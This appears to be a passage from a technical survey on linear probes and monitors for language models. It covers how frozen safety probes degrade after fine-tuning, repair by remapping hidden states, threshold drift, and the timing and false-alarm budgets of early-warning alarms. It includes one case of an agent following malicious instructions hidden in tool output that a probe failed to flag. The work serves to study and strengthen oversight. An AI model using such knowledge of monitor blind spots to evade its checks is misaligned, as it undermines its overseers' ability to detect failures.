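| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. However, the table has fewer independent results than cells. The merged adapters repeat the unmerged ones, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data, so the three fine-tuning rows are based on eight adapters, four per model.

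The property a probe detects mattered as much as the update. Across all twelve updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for the personal-information probe, but in only 8% for the probe that separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound unsafe. Duan could also use information available before the update to partly predict which probes would fail. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. A team could use these predictions to decide which probes to recheck first.

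Duan retrained probes on the updated hidden states in 42 cells to find out whether the properties were still readable. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the loss came from outdated probes.

However, these probes detected safety properties rather than factual knowledge. The prompt alone shows whether it contains a phone number, so a retrained probe can detect this in the hidden states of almost any competent model. But a stored fact is not in the prompt, and training can erase it. Duan's results therefore show how quickly probes go out of date, but are little evidence of how often facts survive training.

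The closest evidence on facts comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which tested probes that separate true from false statements. For statements about cities, a probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B was 95.8% accurate on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the tuned version itself. The base-trained probe was more accurate for statements about inventors and Spanish–English translations, by 2.3 and 4.7 percentage points respectively.

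A probe can keep working well even after the direction it relies on has turned substantially. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them without retraining to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because AUROC barely falls as long as the two groups stay far apart, as in Cao and colleagues' tests. On the reasoning models, the probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the groups, more than the 82% to 86% that the turn alone would predict.

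Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found even smaller changes. Across 18 before-and-after comparisons on public models, the AUROC of their frozen harm probes never moved by more than 0.0058. They can't explain why Duan saw larger falls. Part of the reason may be that Duan used only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged the hidden states over many tokens. When they switched to the last token of the chat template, one model's AUROC fell by 0.048, although that update also changed the prompt format. Cao and colleagues likewise saw much larger changes at that token than at the end of the request.

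Shire and Kim's probes could stop working as alarms even when their AUROC was stable. Shire and Kim had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After instruction tuning, the probe on Mistral 7B flagged 15.1% of them, while its AUROC fell by only 0.006. This resembles the shifted groups in the two-number example, where the ranking stays the same but the threshold is wrong.

The probe's design also matters. Liu and colleagues tested one type that adds trained weights inside the model itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. The AUROC of their small transformer probe fell much less.

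### Mapping the new hidden states back

An outdated probe can often be repaired without any labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, recording the hidden states $h_i$ from the original and $h'_i$ from the updated model for each prompt. Duan then fitted a matrix $A$ so that $Ah'_i$ approximates $h_i$, and gave $Ah'$ to the frozen probe. Each combination of model, update and layer had its own matrix.

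Duan does not specify the fitting method. Shire and Kim tried two in their own tests. Ridge regression chooses the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert A h'_i-h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$$

where the second term discourages large entries in $A$. The other method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows $A$ only to rotate or reflect the hidden states.

Duan tested the repair on 216 cells. The probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in all of the other 111. Success required only recovering half of the lost AUROC or ending above 0.70, but the results were better than that. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

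One of the two controls replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted the map to shuffled pairs, matching each new hidden state with the old hidden state of a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse than no repair, which shows that the benefit depended on matching new and old hidden states from the same prompt.

The map takes only the new hidden states as input, so it can't restore information they no longer contain. A successful repair is therefore good evidence that the information has moved. For factual knowledge, the prompts used to fit the map have to exclude the facts being tested. Otherwise the map may memorize how the original model represented those facts and hide their loss.

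Real changes are also more complicated than a rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied models with at most 160 million parameters and found that frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A matrix plus a constant shift, fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs, restored them fully. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the drop, so training had also stretched or skewed the hidden states.

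Realignment may also leave the threshold wrong. In all 27 cases where Shire and Kim used the ridge map, the share of harmless prompts flagged was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5. Recomputing the threshold from the updated model's scores on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought that share to within 2% of the target in the nine cases where they report this repair. A team that monitors knowledge with a fixed threshold, or with a probe's average score, needs to make a similar correction.

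### Running a frozen and a refitted probe together

Running a frozen and a refitted probe on the same held-out questions gives a simple rule:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Model's answers | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady or worse | The information has moved |
| Falls | Falls | Steady or worse | The hidden states have lost readable information |
| Steady | Steady | Worse | The problem is on the output side |

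In the first case, the team can try a label-free map. If it restores the frozen probe's score, the direction has probably moved. If the answers have also got worse, the later layers may not have adapted to the new direction. In the third case, the team can next check the scores of the candidate answers, the answer format and the layers after the probe, including the output embeddings, where Han and colleagues located much of the forgetting in their models. *Represented but misread* (2026) also gives a reason to probe more than one position. Its probes for a text's authorship transferred from base to post-trained models with little loss at the tokens of the text, but at the answer position post-training had reorganized the information and, in some models, degraded it.

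A model can lose readable information without losing an ability. Dingeto trained Pythia 160M with added classifiers that rewarded it for keeping a record of 64 chosen words in its hidden states, then removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training. The AUROC of refitted probes for these words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 of a model trained without the classifiers. The model had kept the information so readable only because the classifiers rewarded it for doing so. The second row of the table is therefore a reason to test the model's answers, but it doesn't prove that knowledge is gone.

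The amount of labelling the rule requires depends on the type of probe. For a correct-answer probe, the labels record whether a statement is true, which doesn't change during training, so one labelled set works for every checkpoint. For an own-answer probe, the team has to generate and mark new answers before each refit. Marking them already gives the team the model's accuracy, so the probe saves no grading.

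The labelled set also has to be large enough to detect small changes. With 300 test examples, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about ±0.04 under the standard approximation. A fall of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be noise, though comparing both probes on the same questions removes some of that noise. Refitting also adds noise, and a refitted probe that does clearly worse than the frozen one probably had too few training labels.

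The frozen probe's fall can't be split into loss, measured by the refitted probe's fall, and movement, measured by the rest, because the two effects aren't additive. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution against such a split. For the reinforcement-learning run on code, where the frozen probe lost 15 points and the refitted one 7, it would give 7 points of loss and 8 of movement. In the two-number example, suppose training halves the distance between the groups and also turns them by 60 degrees. The frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.64, a drop of 0.28, and the refitted probe's falls to 0.76, a drop of 0.16. The split would attribute the remaining 0.12 to movement, but the same turn without the loss would have lowered the frozen probe's AUROC by 0.16.

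The fall in the refitted probe's score can also overstate the loss, since information can become harder to extract without being lost. Most drops in an old probe's score probably reflect both an outdated probe and information that was lost or became harder to extract. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that after image classifiers had learned a new task, a linear map restored most, but not all, of the old probes' accuracy.

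### What a refitted probe can learn without the model's knowledge

The opposite error is to take a refitted probe's steady score as evidence that the model still knows something it has forgotten. The score can stay steady just because the probe learned the answers from its training labels or from cues in the wording.

Testing on held-out facts keeps the probe from reusing answers it saw in its labels. Every wording of a fact, including its false versions, must be on the same side of the split. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is in the training set and "Australia's capital is Canberra" is in the test set, the probe may have learned the answer from the label. Tsatsos went further and held out whole types of prompt together with their matched opposites, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing a familiar type.

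Random labels show how much a probe can achieve without the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity, because memorization is a legitimate part of knowing a language. That objection matters less here, because the control is used to interpret a probe's score, not to choose the probe.

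For own-answer probes, shuffling labels within groups is more informative than shuffling them all together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among hidden states from the same position in a model's written reasoning. This preserved each position's success rate, so the control probe could still learn which positions were easy. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. With factual questions, a team could shuffle labels within each kind of question, such as birthplaces or capitals. A control probe could learn that capitals are easier than birthplaces, but not which capital questions the model answers correctly.

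A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the text, for example as word counts. It measures how well the wording alone predicts the labels. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe classified whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended with 98.2% accuracy. Text features alone reached 94% to 95%, because the question usually mentioned the year. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on a test set whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, but by as little as 0.03 on other prompts. The margin was wider on Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where word overlap reached 0.759 and the probe 0.964.

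The text-only score doesn't depend on the model, so it stays the same at every checkpoint, and a refitted probe can use the same cues in the text however much the model forgets. If the text alone gives an AUROC of 0.80 and the probe starts at 0.90, erasing every fact might lower the refitted probe's score only to about 0.80. A fall of 0.05 would then be about half of the largest possible fall.

Word counts probably set this floor too low, because even a model that never learned the facts represents more about a text than its word counts. A better floor is a probe refitted on a checkpoint from before the model learned them. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari and colleagues, 2022) defined forgetting in a model's representations as the fall in a refitted probe's accuracy after new training. Hess and colleagues later added a comparison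 with the probe's accuracy before the model trained on the task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduced their finding that when an image model went on to new tasks, the refitted probe's accuracy on an earlier task quickly returned to its level before the model had trained on that task.

Suppose a refitted probe scores 70% before the model learns a set of facts, 90% afterwards and 75% at a later checkpoint. Its accuracy has fallen by only a sixth, but it has lost three quarters of the 20 points gained from learning. For facts learned in pretraining, this comparison requires a checkpoint from before the model learned them. A team without one could add invented facts during training and save a checkpoint just before adding them.

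## How to score lead time

A refitted probe can show that information has gone from the hidden states, but the value of a warning depends on when it comes, and AUROC ignores timing. To compute AUROC for a monitor that scores each token, researchers usually keep only each response's highest score. AUROC is then the chance that a failing response has a higher maximum than a healthy one, and it is the same whether that maximum came a thousand tokens before the failure or after it.

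De Negri and colleagues showed this with one of their probes for endless repetition. In one version, they shuffled the probe's token scores within each response. In another, they kept only each response's highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Neither change affects the maximum, so the AUROC stayed at 0.9998. But when an alarm went off in a failing response, it came before the failure 96% of the time with shuffled scores and 1% of the time when only the highest score was kept.

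The same problem occurs in hospitals. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, which found that the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before doctors had ordered the first test or treatment, so the model's predictions probably depended in part on what the doctors already suspected.

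### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol, PREWARN, that scores alarms by their timing. It requires a marked onset for every failing response and an error budget chosen in advance. For repetition, this budget is the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm. The researcher uses validation data to find the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget, then runs the monitor on test responses with the same threshold and compares the first alarm in each failing response with the onset.

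Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the failing responses in which an alarm went off, $\alpha_r$ the position of the first alarm in response $r$, and $o_r$ the onset. The two main measures are

$$\text{early-warning rate}=\frac{|\{r\in\mathcal{A}:\alpha_r<o_r\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|},\qquad \text{lead}=\operatorname*{median}_{r\in\mathcal{A}}\,(\alpha_r-o_r)$$

A negative lead means the typical alarm came before the failure. Both measures leave out failing responses without an alarm, so a monitor that rarely goes off can look fast. The protocol therefore also includes the detection rate, the share of failing responses with any alarm.

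Warning coverage is the share of tokens that the monitor flags in the 256 tokens before the onset. A monitor can raise its coverage by flagging more text everywhere. On the Apertus model, a rule that counts recently repeated tokens flagged 23% of this window, and the probe flagged 19%. But the rule also flagged 15% of the tokens before the window, compared with 6% for the probe, and its median first alarm came 230 tokens after the onset.

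The last part of the protocol is a chance baseline, which flags each token at random with a probability that uses the same false-alarm budget. De Negri and colleagues tested it alongside the probes and several untrained rules on three models, with ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts and a limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test set. The table shows the results at a 5% budget. As in their paper, "frozen" means a probe on the model's own unmodified hidden states.

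| Model | Monitor | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Random alarms | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after onset |
| Apertus 8B | Output entropy | 100% | 11% | 536 after |
| Apertus 8B | Frozen probe | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random alarms | 29% | 34% | 632 after |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Output entropy | 84% | 12% | 964 after |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen probe | 100% | 59% | 137 before |
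| Mistral 7B | Random alarms | 35% | 17% | 1,254 after |
| Mistral 7B | Output entropy | 97% | 8% | 496 after |
| Mistral 7B | Frozen probe | 99% | 26% | 108 after |

The probe warned of the failure in advance on two models and only detected it on the third. The entropy rule, which triggers when the model has been unusually confident for a while, was hundreds of tokens late on all three. A similar rule based on the probability of the chosen tokens was 347 to 945 tokens late. Both rules were probably late because a model becomes confident about the next token once it has begun to repeat itself, so high confidence is a result of this failure.

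These results concern timing within one response. Because the model's weights never changed, the results cannot show whether a probe or a confidence measure changes first during training. The entropy rule also measures the model's confidence, not how well that confidence matches its accuracy.

A lead time also can't be interpreted without its false-alarm budget. At a budget of 1%, the frozen probe's median alarm on Llama came 250 tokens after the onset. At 10%, it came 368 tokens before. Changing the budget can also change which probe warns earlier. De Negri and colleagues compared the frozen probe with one at the same layer that had extra adapter weights trained below it. The adapted probe's alarm came later than the frozen probe's at a 1% budget (306 tokens after the onset) but earlier at 5% (236 tokens before).

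Placing the onset later also lengthens every lead. In ten Apertus responses, the language model marked the loop 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewer did. With the language model's marks, the frozen probe's median lead was 190 tokens instead of 172.

### Alarms that only measure waiting

The random alarms in the table went off in about a third of the failing responses but only 5% of the healthy ones, and reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90, even though they use no information about the text. This happens because responses that fall into a loop run to the token limit, so a random alarm has more tokens on which to go off.

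In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in monitors for robot failures. They replaced the monitor with a clock that reads no sensor and raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps. On the PushT task, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, while a published failure detector had 0.712. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Successful attempts ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while failed ones ran to the 38-step limit. In 816 new episodes with another robot model, changing only the rule for ending an attempt raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

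Training runs also differ in length, and longer runs have more time to forget, so an alarm that always goes off at step 1,000 would catch many of them. A team can guard against this by calibrating a clock, an alarm based only on the step count, to the same budget as its other monitors. It can also follow Li and colleagues and compare only the cases still running at a fixed step, where the clock scores exactly 0.5. At a quarter of the maximum length, the published detector's balanced accuracy on PushT was only 0.533.

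### From responses to training runs

A team can apply PREWARN to training by treating each run as one response and each checkpoint as one token. The onset is then a lasting fall in accuracy on a fixed set of questions, always asked in the same way. One workable rule is to date the onset to the first of three consecutive checkpoints with accuracy at least five points below the average of the run's first few checkpoints.

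An average is a safer reference than the earlier peak. The highest of ten independent noisy measurements lies about one and a half standard errors above the true value, so a model that has lost nothing will seem to have fallen from its peak. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, recall of old facts rose for a few steps just before it collapsed, which would also inflate the peak.

The fall has to last because accuracy can dip and recover, as it did after a 12-point drop in Xi and colleagues' reinforcement learning run. That drop might count as an onset if the team used the first crossing, but not if the fall had to last until the end of training. The team can use later checkpoints to date the onset, but an alarm may use only what was available at the time. Li and colleagues count evidence as available only once it has been processed. If testing a checkpoint takes as long as 50 training steps,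 an alarm based on the step 300 checkpoint can't be raised until step 350.

Several kinds of run need a rule of their own:

- A run that never fails has no lead time, but it is where false alarms come from. It is healthy only up to its last step, and might have failed later.
- If a run fails before its first checkpoint, no monitor could have given a warning. The team should report how many such runs there were and leave them out of the lead. A signal that has already moved by the first checkpoint has an unknown start, which is one reason the onset lag estimated on Pythia settled so little.
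- A failing run without an alarm can count against the detection rate, as in PREWARN. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead charges a missed alarm with every remaining step from the onset to the end. This penalizes a monitor that seldom goes off, but the penalty depends on how long the run continued.
- If the team stops a run because of an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have failed. A test of a monitor therefore has to let runs continue.

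Lead time can be measured in training steps or training tokens, and tokens are better for comparing runs with different batch sizes. Neither unit makes all runs comparable, because Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the same process could give twice the lead time at half the learning rate.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test on real training runs, using 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. The failures included collapsed rewards and jumps in the loss that never recovered, but not lost knowledge. The monitors used logged training metrics, not hidden states or the expected calibration error (ECE). In one test, a monitor was given a stretch of a failing run and the same stretch of two healthy runs from the same source, so it could not identify the failing run from elapsed time. The best language models reached an AUROC of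 0.73 when the stretch ended 2% of the planned run length before the failure. None exceeded 0.67 when it ended 10% before.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the monitors throughout each run and allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. Boosted decision trees, which used simple statistics of the curves, caught 41% of the failures, and the language models did no better. A threshold on how far the model had moved from its starting version caught more. But the researchers had used that same distance to label 38 of the 100 failures, so the threshold's higher catch rate was partly a result of how they defined failure.

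If a team computes ECE and accuracy from the same answers, a chance dip in accuracy will also raise the ECE of an overconfident model at that checkpoint. Using half the questions to date the onset of knowledge loss and the other half to run the monitors removes this shared noise. The team should also include accuracy as a monitor, on the monitoring half and at the same budget as the others, because a probe that goes off no earlier than a small fall in accuracy adds little.

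According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, warning signs in the logs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and falling output entropy is the most predictive. The guide sensibly recommends setting each threshold before the run. But that lead time is hard to judge without knowing how often the same signs appear in healthy runs. Zhao and colleagues also found that, at a fixed budget, most failures gave no usable warning.

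### An invented example

In this made-up example, a team fine-tunes a model and tests it every 100 steps. The probe's alarm goes off at step 300 and the ECE alarm at step 500. At step 600, accuracy is five points below its starting level, and it stays there. The probe's lead time is therefore 300 steps, and the ECE's is 100.

Accuracy crossed the threshold between steps 500 and 600, so the true lead is between 200 and 300 steps for the probe and between 0 and 100 for the ECE, which may have given almost no warning.

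No onset rule can change which alarm came first in this run, but it can change which of them counts as a warning. Suppose accuracy had already fallen by two points at step 400. With an onset rule of two points, the ECE alarm is 100 steps late. Over several runs, the rule can also change which monitor looks better:

| Run | Probe alarm | ECE alarm | Onset, two-point fall | Onset, five-point fall |
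|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| 3 | 600 | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| 4 | 400 | 900 | 300 | 800 |

The probe gives a warning in more runs than the ECE under the five-point rule (all four versus three), but in fewer under the two-point rule (one versus two). A team should therefore choose the rule before looking at the alarms, and report whether the ranking stays the same under a stricter and a looser one.

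The false-alarm budgets matter as much. Suppose the probe's alarm went off in five of the team's 20 healthy runs, but the ECE alarm went off in only one. Then the probe's lead in run 1 came partly from a more sensitive threshold. If the team makes that threshold strict enough that the probe's alarm also goes off in only one healthy run, its alarm in run 1 might move from step 300 to step 600, which is later than the ECE alarm at step 500.

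When a failure comes late in a run, most random alarms will come before it. In a run with 20 checkpoints and an onset at the 18th, about 85% of random alarms would precede the onset, because 17 of the 20 checkpoints do. An early-warning rate of 85% would then be no better than chance, so the team has to compare each monitor's rate with that of random alarms at the same budget.

### How many runs a test needs

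Each run gives one first alarm at most, so extra checkpoints do not replace extra runs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many healthy cases it takes to certify a false-alarm budget. Suppose a team records the highest score in each of $m$ independent healthy runs and sets the threshold at the highest of them all. The chance that more than a share $\alpha$ of future healthy runs would exceed this threshold is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To bring that chance down to 5%, a team needs

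$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 healthy runs for a budget of 5%, 29 for 10% and 14 for 20%. The calculation covers only false alarms, and the threshold may be too high to detect anything. In Gao's test of whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

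The false-alarm budget must also apply to the whole run. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint and the checkpoints are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checkpoints and 64% over 20. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the true chance should be lower, but the rate per checkpoint isn't enough to calculate it. Calibrating on each run's highest score, as above, avoids this problem.

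De Negri and colleagues had more than 3,000 healthy validation responses for each model, but no team can repeat a large pretraining run 59 times. The healthy runs must therefore come from short fine-tuning runs or small models, and a threshold set on them may not suit the large run. Even within one benchmark, thresholds that Gao set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced 19% to 20% on test cases. Having few failing runs also makes the estimated warning rate imprecise. If six of ten failing runs give a warning, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 31% to 83%.

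### Noise floors

An alarm threshold or onset rule has to be larger than the changes that chance produces. An accuracy of 0.70 measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{1000}}\approx0.014$$

If the team draws new questions for each checkpoint, the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.02, so a two-point fall could easily be due to chance. Reusing the same questions reduces the standard error. For example, if 6% of the answers go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two points, but the standard error is only 0.010.

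Chance also inflates ECE, because ECE counts every deviation in a bin's measured accuracy as a positive gap. If a perfectly calibrated model's 1,000 answers are sorted into ten bins of 100, each with a true accuracy of 0.70, the measured accuracy in each bin has a standard error of 0.046. A normally distributed error has an average size of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard error. The model would therefore have an ECE of about 0.037 even though its true calibration error is zero.

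This floor hides small changes. If confidence in every bin rose to 0.03 above true accuracy, the expected ECE would rise only from 0.037 to about 0.044. That rise of 0.007 is smaller than the standard deviation of a single measurement, which is about 0.009 because of chance variation in the sample of questions. An ECE alarm could therefore come late even if the model's confidence had moved early. With ten bins of 1,000 answers each, the floor drops to 0.012. Average confidence minus accuracy has no such floor, since positive and negative sampling errors cancel, but it misses real gaps that cancel between bins.

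Sampling error affects probes too. An AUROC measured on 300 examples can be off by 0.04, as noted earlier, so if one signal is tested on ten times as many questions as the other, the comparison partly reflects the difference in test set size.

### Adding up small changes

A fall too small to trigger an alarm at one checkpoint may still be convincing if it persists. Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that studies how quickly one can recognize a change in a stream of measurements while rarely raising a false alarm. Its standard rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let $d_t$ be how far a signal lies below its normal level at checkpoint $t$, and $\delta$ the smallest fall worth detecting. The team keeps a running sum

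$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit $h$. In a healthy run $d_t$ averages zero, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a fall of $\delta$, it grows by $\delta/2$ per checkpoint on average.

For example, suppose a probe's AUROC is normally 0.850, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $h$ is 0.025. If the next four checkpoints give 0.845, 0.835, 0.830 and 0.825, the sum is 0, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.030, and the alarm goes off at the fourth. A simple alarm with a threshold of 0.820 would not have gone off.

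No rule can be arbitrarily fast. If false alarms come once every $\gamma$ checkpoints on average, the expected delay after a change is at least roughly

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average evidence that each checkpoint provides after the change. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent between checkpoints, $D=\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With one false alarm per 100 checkpoints and a fall as large as the noise, the minimum delay is about nine checkpoints. Halving the noise reduces it to little more than two.

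This delay starts when the signal changes, so a signal that changes before accuracy does can still trigger an alarm too late. Suppose a probe's score starts to fall 500 steps before accuracy does, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. A delay of nine checkpoints would put the alarm 400 steps after accuracy starts to fall. More frequent checkpoints or a larger test set would then help more than a different probe.

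Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to the tokens of a response and asked how soon a detector could flag that a model had begun to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the estimated minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the cases they caught and a linear one took 31, but most detectors caught less than a third of all cases. When Itkin counted every miss as the maximum delay, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

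A better score for each token cut the detection delay by about 13 tokens compared with the linear detector, and accumulating the scores cut it by another 4.5. A training team should therefore expect CUSUM to help a good signal somewhat, but not to make up for a poor one. Like the entropy rule in PREWARN's tests, these detectors react after the failure has begun. Itkin measured how late they were, but not whether the text or the model's probabilities showed any sign of the failure beforehand.

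### A score that recognizes the setting

An alarm that comes early and within its budget may still have the wrong cause. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of a robot-control model. A black rectangle over part of the camera image had cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. The best probe separated the steps shortly before a failure from other steps in the failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.972.

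They warn that the probe may have recognized the altered image or a familiar starting position instead of the coming failure, because training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the image shook instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the steps on undisturbed attempts, the probe still raised 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. Its lead times are uncertain in any case, because a simple program dated the failures and nobody checked the dates. Some of those dates may fall well after the last point at which the robot could have recovered.

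The same mistake is easy to make in a study of forgetting. Suppose every failing run trains on Korean text and every healthy run on English instructions. A monitor could then separate them perfectly from the first checkpoint just by detecting the language, and its lead time would look excellent. The healthy runs should include some that train on the same Korean text but keep their old knowledge, for instance because English stayed in the training mix. The test runs should use datasets, learning rates and random seeds that were not used to build the monitor or set its threshold. When a frozen probe triggers the alarm, the team can refit it on the same checkpoint, following the paired-probe rule, to see whether the new data have only moved the information.
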